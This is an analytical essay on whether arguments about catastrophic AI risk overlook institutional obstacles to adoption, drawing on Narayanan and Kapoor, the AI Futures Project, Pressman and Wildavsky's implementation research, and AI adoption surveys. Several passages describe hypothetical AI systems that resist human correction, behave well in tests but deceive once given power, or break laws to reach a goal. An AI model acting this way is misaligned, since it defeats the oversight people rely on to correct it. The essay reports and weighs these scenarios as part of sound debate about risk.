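# Are AI-risk arguments naive about putting technology to work among people and institutions?

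## What the objection claims and the terms it uses

People who warn of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced systems could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scenarios into two pathways. In one, people misuse AI or cause accidents with it, for instance by getting a model's help to make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. This second scenario usually assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that, like people, performs well across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which surpasses people.

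Some critics reply that AI-risk arguments overlook how slowly technology is adopted. Software that does very well in a laboratory still has to reach offices, hospitals and ministries, where people have to pay for it, learn to use it and check its work, and often fight over it. On this view, it is naive to predict what will happen from what a system can do alone.

Much of the dispute is among three groups of writers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They were a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton when Thompson (2026) described their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They class AI with electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to take decades. Their usual opponent is the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group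 led by Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the group's scenario *AI 2027* has AI agents overtaking humans at virtually every task within two years. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take a different position from both groups. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they say that writers on AGI treat institutions as something AGI will dissolve.

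### The terms, worked through one example

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws still unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. This describes the model's **capability**, meaning what it can do when competently used, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

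**Deployment** means putting a system to work with access to real users, data or tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes an access programme called Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic limits its Mythos model to a few major technology companies. If Anthropic's staff use the model on the company's own systems, that is internal deployment, which doesn't require any customers.

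**Adoption** is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, as when a security team runs the model over its own code. **Diffusion** is the social process through which adoption spreads and deepens, until small hospitals and regional airlines routinely check their software this way. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this distinction and add that diffusion can require new structures inside firms and changes in norms and law. They also distinguish two earlier stages: invention, which produces new methods such as the language model itself, and innovation, which turns methods into products.

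A technology can be deployed long before it diffuses. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Adopting a technology also doesn't by itself determine what changes. When an AI model finds a software flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect that some systems won't get timely patches, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks before continuous patching becomes normal.

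**Power** is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability. Mythos has almost no power on a sealed test machine, but it would have a good deal if it had an administrator's password at a bank, even though its capability would be the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case on this distinction. They point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They therefore want analysts to focus on power rather than intelligence. They divide the feared sequence into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power has to follow. As they describe their opponents, people who fear superintelligence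 are pessimistic about blocking the step from capability to power, and so rely entirely on alignment, which means getting a powerful system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to block that step with audits, monitoring and tight limits on what a system may access.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a fuzzy concept can still support firm comparisons. It borrows a parody from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others, which applies the standard complaints about "superintelligence" to size. The parody argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because "larger" could refer to height or weight and it is unclear how to classify a very long, thin snake. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person. This is a fair defence of talking about intelligence, but it does not address the claim that intelligence and power are different things.

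A better reason for doubt is that some capabilities are themselves ways to gain access. A model that diagnoses illness has no influence over patients until a clinician or patient consults it, but a model that finds holes in login systems may be able to break in by itself, once it has a network connection and a goal that breaking in would serve. The gap between that kind of capability and power can be small, but its size depends on the defences the model meets, so a definition can't settle it.

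### The objection in premises

Swoboda and colleagues observe that scepticism about AI risk lives mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, where its steps stay implicit. They reconstruct three popular sceptical arguments as numbered premises, without pinning the whole of any argument on a particular person. The objection from practical obstacles can take the same form:

1. AI causes a catastrophe only if someone puts it to use.
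2. Putting it to use depends on people and institutions, which delay, err and resist.
3. Arguments for catastrophic risk pass from what AI can do to what will happen, and leave this out.
4. Therefore they overstate how soon disaster would come, or how probable it is.

The opening premise is close to the summary in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, which says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They remark that many readers find this thesis almost tautological. It nearly is if "use" is read broadly enough to include a laboratory running its own model or a thief running a stolen copy. But the premise about delay and resistance is plausible because it concerns wide adoption by organisations, which involves procurement committees, regulators and staff who need retraining. The objection has to keep to one meaning of "use", because the delays to wide adoption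 are real but catastrophe may not require it. Catastrophe does require someone to run the model, but the delays to that may be trivial.

Whether AI-risk arguments leave out institutions depends on the argument. Swoboda and colleagues describe the standard case for a hostile superintelligence roughly like this. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI, and almost any goal gives the system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. It may quickly surpass human ability by improving itself. When people try to correct it, it resists, and it wins because it is so much more capable than they are. The objection applies to the claim that the system wins, the only step that concerns the world rather than the system. That claim is supported by a list of the system's talents: strategic planning, persuasion, and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities.

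The objection applies less to the AI Futures Project, whose members do discuss adoption. They expect the most aggressive users to set the pace, and in their scenario the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. They may be wrong about all three, but that would be different from overlooking adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay doesn't address the military case.

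The argument also needs a premise that critics seldom state, which is that obstacles hold back harm more than they hold back whatever would prevent it. Otherwise, leaving obstacles out of an estimate of risk would not make the estimate too high. Institutional error, in particular, can add to harm. The essay on social technology that the Knight First Amendment Institute published gives the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

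A claim about how soon something will happen also needs different support from a claim about how probable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing a median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Even if change is slow in the median outcome, there may still be a small chance that it is fast, and those who warn of catastrophe mostly worry about that chance.

### Three things the objection can be aimed at

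Critics use this objection against forecasts of how fast AI will spread, against scenarios in which a hostile plan succeeds, and against the remedies proposed by people worried about AI. These disputes are separate, and a good point in one can be useless in another.

Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, attributes slow diffusion to the social and economic changes that a new technology requires, and to the political struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. If regional banks took ten years to adopt flaw-finding models for these reasons, the delay would matter greatly for a forecast about jobs in bank security. But it would not stop a criminal group that had one copy of such a model, and would even help it.

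Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the fear of an AI catastrophically misreading its orders rests on "dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world". Organisations, they say, let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with more. This filter could work even if AI spread within a couple of years, provided that organisations keep to the sequence and bad behaviour shows up early. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power, but they class such deception as an engineering problem, while their critics think it is the main problem.

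Many people who expect disaster favour nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain the technology. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that even the "easy" policies on which different sides can agree will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if these fail there is little hope for more radical ones. Even if they are right, the danger is no smaller. Showing that a proposed treaty would fail gives a critic a case against the treaty and, if the threat is real, a reason to worry more.

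The participants see some of this themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic argument, that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, and a safety argument, that people can control AI without first aligning it. They say the two overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. Farrell sums up the disagreement as "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths are servant monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters, and Farrell uses them to stand for AI with an agenda of its own.

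### Naive arguments and false conclusions

*AI as Social Technology* makes the charge of naivety in its broadest form. Farrell and Shalizi say that writers on AGI treat it as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the dross of human institutions and leave undiluted progress. They start from the idea that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are themselves technologies for processing information. Each compresses a complicated society into something people can handle, such as a price or a census category. This compression discards information, and people fight over the result because some gain by it and others lose. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another technology of this kind, a view they developed earlier in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They expect messy trade-offs when AI interacts with the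 older technologies, with some problems eased and others made worse.

Farrell and Shalizi direct most of their detailed criticism at enthusiasts who would replace officials with AI. One of the two once asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of these jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi argue that officials constantly weigh goals that share no common measure, as the US War Production Board did with military and civilian needs, and that optimisation provides no objective way to do this.

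That seems right, and it is a strong argument against AGI as a civil service. It applies poorly to catastrophe, because a system that could never run a ministry well might still be able to wreck one. Their remark about the "rationalist" tradition applies better. They say this tradition, which has dominated internal debates over AI, models people and AI agents as individual strategic reasoners and has only recently begun to think systematically about collective behaviour.

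Farrell and Shalizi object to what accounts centred on AGI leave out. They do not claim to have refuted anyone's forecast, and they write that they are neither testing such accounts nor predicting the future. They mention *AI 2027* only near the end, as part of a debate they would like to leave behind.

An argument can be naive, in the sense that it skips a step it needs, and still reach a true conclusion. Sometimes the argument is naive and the conclusion is also false. For example, in an interview with Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), Yascha Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said that in eighteen months robots would be building skyscrapers there.

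In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor judge its technical predictions eerily accurate but its predictions about social effects wrong in their overall direction, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded the latter. This is only one forecaster, but his record fits the suspicion that skill at predicting capability does not carry over to predicting consequences. The consequences will not necessarily be milder than forecast, because people who leave out institutions and habits seem to overestimate some effects and miss others. In the same guide Narayanan and Kapoor note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised, while "AI psychosis" among chatbot users surprised most observers.

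Someone who hears about Mythos and immediately concludes that banks face a wave of break-ins is reasoning naively, because they ignore whether banks will repair the flaws. But the conclusion looks more plausible when the repairs are included, along with the delays that Schneier and Raghavan expect.

Defenders of the risk arguments have three replies available, each aimed at a different part of the objection:

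- **Capability is separable from adoption.** People can find out what a model can do before anyone adopts it, so an argument about capability may leave adoption to a later premise without having overlooked it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were by then working with the *AI 2027* authors on a joint statement of shared views, come partway towards this when they call capability thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact.
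- **Some routes to harm bypass adoption.** An AI company can put its newest model to work on its own research without a single customer, and an attacker needs one copy and one victim. In a footnote to their guide Narayanan and Kapoor allow that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, that is, if AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.
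- **Obstacles also slow protection.** This goes after the unstated premise about which way the delays cut. An airline that needs three years to approve a new security tool is unlikely to be quick about installing the patches that the tool shows it to need.

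## Why plans with many steps fail, and when persistence rescues them

The objection from practical obstacles relies on an older idea from the study of government, that a plan that needs many things to go right will usually fail, even when each is likely. The best-known statement is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973, third edition 1984). The two political scientists studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that achieved very little despite having money and facing little open opposition.

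### The Oakland jobs programme

In the mid-1960s the US government set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA) to help districts with persistent unemployment. Riots had just broken out in the Watts district of Los Angeles, and Oakland had a reputation as the city most likely to riot next. Oakland also looked like a place where federal money would work. According to Wicker's (1973) review, also titled *Implementation*, the city had a highly competent manager and a port commission known worldwide for its container shipping, and local officials had already given the EDA detailed plans. Within months the EDA committed more than $20 million to a few public works and business loans.

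The money was supposed to create jobs indirectly. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes a plan in which the EDA would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers. The EDA expected 3,000 jobs within a few years. *Boekbespreking van: Implementation* (Maarse, 1976), a Dutch review of the book, reports that by 1969 the EDA had spent only $3 million of about $23 million, and employment had risen far less than it had predicted.

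Pressman and Wildavsky called the causes of the programme's failure "prosaic and everyday". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to what they had agreed. Congress had also kept the law vague on purpose because its aims conflicted, and the vagueness caused some of the later trouble.

Pressman and Wildavsky thought the length of a delay depended on how many decisions a programme needed, whether participants favoured it, how strongly they felt, and what resources they controlled. Strength of feeling was a particular problem in Oakland, because people could support the programme and still have more urgent things to do, and their enthusiasm had to last through long delays. This limits how far the case applies to AI risk. It explains well how a plan fails when its supporters are half-hearted, but we can learn much less from it about a small group that wants one thing badly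 and doesn't need anyone's permission.

Accounts differ on how badly the programme failed. Wicker mentions a 1968 book in which the EDA's own representative in Oakland portrayed it as a major success. Maarse complains that Pressman and Wildavsky never quite settle the question, since participants understood the aims differently and some could see a delay where others saw a failure. The spending figures are hard to dismiss, but they show only that the programme was very late by 1969, and some of the money could still have done good afterwards.

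Pressman and Wildavsky chose the Oakland programme because its prospects had looked good. We can learn more from a failure under seemingly favourable conditions than from one that was hopeless from the start. The choice was sensible, but Oakland is still only one case. Maarse thinks they generalise from it too readily, and O'Toole says they told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

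### Multiplying the approvals

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the Oakland programme, each a decision it needed in order to continue. Together these required 70 clearances, or agreements by individual participants. Nobody had foreseen most of the decision points.

Suppose each clearance has the same chance *p* of coming through, and a single refusal stops the plan. Suppose also that the clearances are independent, so one person's consent doesn't change the chance of another's. The chance of getting all 70 is then *p*⁷⁰.

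| Chance of each clearance | Chance of getting all 70 | Number of clearances at which the chance of getting them all drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 69 |

This arithmetic makes even a programme that nearly everybody likes seem doomed. A journal review quoted on Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation* page predicts that readers will stop wondering why programmes fail and start wondering how any succeed. Pressman and Wildavsky similarly write, in a passage reproduced in *Can Implementation Work?*, that people should normally expect new programmes to fail to get off the ground, and to take considerable time even at best.

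The counts of 30 and 70 come from the Oakland case, but the percentages don't. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed the evidence for the model's probabilities and found no empirical basis for them. He also tested how much the supposed proof depends on the model's assumptions, and concluded that it depends on them entirely. As the table shows, the programme almost certainly fails if each clearance has a 95% chance, but it succeeds about half the time at 99% and 93% of the time at 99.9%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether, for example, a city official is 95% or 99% likely to approve a building plan, which hardly anyone could judge by intuition.

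Governments carry out plenty of programmes that need dozens of approvals, which is a further reason for suspicion. If a model implies that this should almost never happen, either the approvals were much more likely than the model assumes or a refusal did not end the programme.

### Knowledge that planners lack

A plan can also fail because its planners don't know enough about the place where it has to work. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a critique of central economic planning. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper, for instance, may earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. No planning office can gather all such facts, because there are too many, they change daily, and much of what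 people know never gets into statistics.

The political scientist James Scott applied a related idea to governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). One of his examples is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the eighteenth century. Foresters wanted timber they could count and predict, so they replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. They also cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which they had left out of their calculations because nobody sold them. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse because the soil had depended on the undergrowth and dead wood.

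Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical skill people acquire by dealing with a particular place or task. A ship's captain who has crossed an ocean still takes on a local pilot to enter harbour, because the pilot knows that port's currents and sandbanks. Scott argues that formal plans usually work only because people on the spot fill in what the plans omit. Workers can therefore bring a factory to a halt without striking, by following the official rules to the letter.

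This argument supports the objection from practical obstacles by explaining why individual steps are less likely to work than they look on paper, which the Oakland arithmetic does not do. It would help to explain why factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, and why some well-funded weapons programmes failed for lack of know-how that no manual contained. It applies to any planner, however clever, who works mainly from written descriptions.

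But neither author supports the conclusion that outsiders can't get things done. Hayek also explained how markets put scattered knowledge to use. When the price of tin rises, manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. In the same way, somebody with money can hire the harbour pilot. A planner needs either local knowledge or a way to get help from people who have it, and getting help is often much easier.

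Scott's cases also should not reassure anyone worried about catastrophe, because some of the schemes in his book did enormous harm even though they failed to achieve what their planners intended. Soviet collectivisation led to famine, as grain policy in Maoist China later did. Scott thinks the worst disasters happen when a government with ambitious simplifying plans also has the power to force them through and faces a society too weak to resist. So someone who shows that a plan would not work has not yet shown that other people would be safe from it.

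### Elinor Bowen's reply

Elinor Bowen answered Pressman and Wildavsky in a 1982 article, *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*. She agreed that probability theory was useful for studying implementation, but argued that they had used too little of it. Multiplication gives the chance that every event on a list happens. An additive rule gives the chance that at least one of several events happens, which matters when people can try again. Conditional probabilities give the chance of one event once another has happened, which matters when an early approval makes later ones easier to get. Including these rules made Bowen markedly more optimistic about long plans.

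Bowen linked this optimism to four tactics that officials might use. The simplest is persistence, or asking again after a refusal. Another is to package clearances, so that participants vote once on several items. If a plan needs 20 approvals at 90% each, it succeeds 12% of the time. If its backers can combine these into 10 packages, each with a 90% chance, it succeeds 35% of the time. This assumes a package is as easy to approve as a single item, which will often be false when one participant hates something in it.

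Bowen's third tactic is to start a bandwagon. Suppose the first five approvals each have a 90% chance, but once they are secured nobody wants to be the one who blocks the plan, so the other fifteen each have a 98% chance. The plan then succeeds 44% of the time. Finally, planners can settle for a reduced policy. A plan that still works with any two of its 20 parts missing succeeds about 68% of the time, even though each part still has a 10% chance of failing.

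A year earlier, Zeckhauser (1981) argued in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains from it, who loses, and by how much. He examined ten pieces of environmental legislation and described how their backers could spread the gains and losses by attaching a measure to other bills, phasing it in, or exploiting uncertainty about its effects. If that is right, planners partly control the chance of approval, because they can change a proposal they expect to be refused before they submit it.

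Bowen's reply shows that a long list of necessary steps isn't enough to prove that a plan will fail. It doesn't show that most long plans succeed, because her optimism comes from the structure of the calculation, and Alexander's complaint about missing evidence applies to any percentages someone might put into it. Alexander goes further than Bowen and suggests that successful implementation may need organisations to depend on one another. If so, the assumption of independence would be wrong most often in the cases that work.

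### One plan under different assumptions

Keeping the steps fixed while changing everything else shows most clearly how much these assumptions matter. For example, a plan might have 20 independent steps, all necessary, each with a 90% chance of working on any given attempt.

| What happens after a failure | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ends | 0.9²⁰ | 12% |
| The planner gets one free retry at each step | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
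| The planner gets one retry, but half of all first failures end the plan | 0.945²⁰ | 32% |
| The plan ends, but there are ten independent plans and only one has to work | 1 − 0.878¹⁰ | 73% |
| As above, but the plans run one after another and each failed plan has a 50% chance of stopping all later ones | 0.122 × (1 + 0.439 + 0.439² + … + 0.439⁹) | 22% |

If each step can be retried once without penalty, it fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. That extra attempt per step turns a plan that nearly always fails into one that usually works.

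The third row shows how quickly this advantage disappears when a failed first attempt has a 50% chance of ending the plan. That could happen because a guard notices a break-in, or because the people paying for the plan lose patience. Each step now has a 94.5% chance of success: 90% from the first attempt, plus 4.5% (10% × 50% × 90%) from a second attempt after a failure that doesn't end the plan.

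The same 32% results if half of all first failures have a cause that a second attempt can't overcome. Local knowledge matters again here, because persistence helps people much more when they can find out why they failed than when they can only repeat the same attempt. A planner who has misunderstood how a harbour works and tries again with the same chart will run the ship onto the same sandbank.

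The last two rows assume ten plans, each with the same 12% chance of success as before. If a failed plan doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 73%. If each failure has an even chance of alerting opponents and ending the series, that chance drops to 22%.

### What decides a case

All five rows of the table have 20 steps, but the results range from 12% to 82%. This suggests that the number of steps, which gets most of the attention in arguments of this kind, deserves less. The damage from a failure, whether it alerts opponents, and the number of attempts matter at least as much. So does independence, both among the steps within a plan and among the plans in a series.

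Someone who tries stolen passwords on thousands of accounts needs only a few things to go right. A failed login does the attacker almost no harm and usually alarms nobody, and one success may be enough. People who plot to overthrow a government need many collaborators, and a single informer can get them all arrested. Practical obstacles are a very good reason to expect the plot to fail, but they don't justify expecting every account to stay safe. A forecast of catastrophe from AI might resemble either case, so having many steps isn't by itself a reason to dismiss it.

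Independence is the hardest of these conditions to judge. Suppose the 20-step plan faces easy conditions half the time, when each step has a 99% chance of working, and hard conditions the other half, when each has an 81% chance. The average for a step is still 90%, but the plan now succeeds 42% of the time instead of 12%, because it usually gets all the way through under easy conditions. Early successes are also evidence that conditions are easy, so after ten of them, the chance that the next step works has risen from 90% to about 97%. Anyone who multiplies twenty 90% estimates misses this, because the estimate for a late step should assume that all the earlier ones have worked.

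Shared conditions have the reverse effect on a series of plans, making it less likely that at least one succeeds. Ten groups that all lack the same piece of know-how, for example, are not much more dangerous than one such group. Ten independent plans with a 42% chance each would almost certainly produce at least one success. If all ten face the same conditions, and those are hard half the time, the chance of at least one success falls to 57%.

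Multiplying the chances of each step can therefore make a risk look too small, partly because people treat linked steps as independent. A list of steps also normally describes only one route, and others may lead to the same result. Splitting any plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless, too. If somebody splits a step with a 90% chance into two equally likely steps, each must have a chance of about 95%. A critic who gives both 90% lowers the overall estimate without any new evidence.

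Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps can also make a risk look too large, because people can include only the steps they have thought of. In Oakland, most of the decision points surprised competent officials who had prepared detailed plans. A list of the necessary approvals drawn up in 1966 would have been much shorter than the one Pressman and Wildavsky compiled afterwards, and would have led to a far more optimistic forecast. Scenarios of AI catastrophe could miss steps in the same way, since nobody has been through one and learned what was missing. Later steps in a hostile plan can also get harder, because each success gives the victims more to notice and a stronger reason to fight back, whereas a popular programme can gain support as it proceeds.

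## How fast organisations adopt AI and what that shows about risk

Adopting a technology takes many steps, but organisations can usually try again when a step fails. A hospital can replace a bad diagnostic tool, and a bank whose staff ignore a new chatbot can train them to use it or buy a different one. Obstacles therefore tend to delay adoption rather than prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to add up to decades before AI has its large economic effects. The AI Futures Project thinks the delays will be short for the few organisations that matter most.

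### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Each stage has its own obstacles and needs a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
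| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI | Systems become capable before they become reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on methods is the least convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But AI has advanced quickly. Their argument doesn't depend on this limit, since they say their reasoning about products and diffusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since written,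 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor say this took over two decades because safety limited how much driving the developers could add in each round. They also expect developers to encounter a lot of tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation have but never write down, so some of the learning must happen separately in each industry or even each firm.

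The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and that future AI may need less. This is a reasonable answer about learning, but it leaves out the time other people need to trust the result. A regulator can license a teenager after a short test because people know roughly how teenage drivers fail, but a new kind of driver might fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

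Early adoption depends on habits, which can change faster than expected. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites the low use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models as evidence of slow diffusion, but adds that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The increase came from OpenAI removing a choice that most users never made, not from users learning anything new, so at least some of the delay was a fault in the product.

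Adaptation is harder to speed up, because it often needs many parties to agree. The guide's example is air traffic control. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious, and offering better software would not change that.

### Electric motors and a sepsis alarm

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical case from Paul David's study of how factories adopted electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with a large electric motor left the rest of the factory unchanged. The gains came when owners rearranged the whole factory to follow the order of production.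 According to the essay, they also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, and they learned what worked only through experiments across many industries.

A firm that gives its staff chatbots and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one big motor, so large gains could well take a long time. But the comparison may overstate how hard AI is to adopt. Rebuilding a factory is expensive, and an owner might sensibly wait until the old one wears out. The AI Futures Project argues that AI fits into existing work much more easily, because people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

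David's case is also about how long benefits took to arrive. Electricity could start a fire or kill a worker on its first day in a factory, decades before it raised output. A slow rise in productivity is therefore weak evidence of how soon a technology will cause harm, unless the harm also depends on reorganising work.

The medical case bears more directly on risk. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in validation the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, information a hospital would not have when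 it needed an early warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the Epic case to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Epic's failure gives hospitals a good reason to stay with such techniques, but the tool reached hospitals before people understood what was wrong with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument assumes that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones, whereas here a misleading test was enough to gain that trust. The episode is good evidence that test results can mislead people, but it is also evidence against relying on institutions to notice in time.

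### What the adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks and counts a firm as using AI if it used any in the previous two weeks, so a company that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that reorganised itself around AI.

The Bureau used to ask firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The Economic Innovation Group reports that adoption by that measure rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and 17.3% of firms reported using AI. Most of that jump presumably comes from the new wording.

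Adoption has grown steadily since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures, gives 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The Bureau then changed its wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

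The share of US firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026. At that rate, half of them would use AI by about the end of 2029. Some use of AI would then be common within years rather than decades, although Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about adaptation, which comes later.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports a similar match for the first half of 2025. Unlike the officials in Oakland, these firms seem to know roughly what obstacles they face,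 at least in starting to use AI.

Other surveys produce very different totals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment, so large employers count for more than small ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a worldwide survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC.

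| Source | Who answered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US employers, early October 2026 | The firm used AI for anything in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US employers, November 2025 to January 2026, weighted by employment | The firm used AI in at least one function | 32% |
| Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | The person uses generative AI for work | about 41% |
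| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 Goldman Sachs programme alumni, August 2026 | The business uses AI | 86% |
| The Tribune | The same alumni | The business has fully integrated AI into core operations | 15% |
| Business Standard | Workers worldwide | The person uses generative AI daily | 14% |
| Business Standard | Workers worldwide | The person uses AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps | 6% |

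AI can look ubiquitous or marginal depending on whether one quotes 86% or 6%. The figures are consistent because AI use is widespread but limited. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives regularly use AI, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

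Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point with older data. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies an assumption that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. The overall gain is small mainly because people use AI for so few hours.

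### More code, but not much more software

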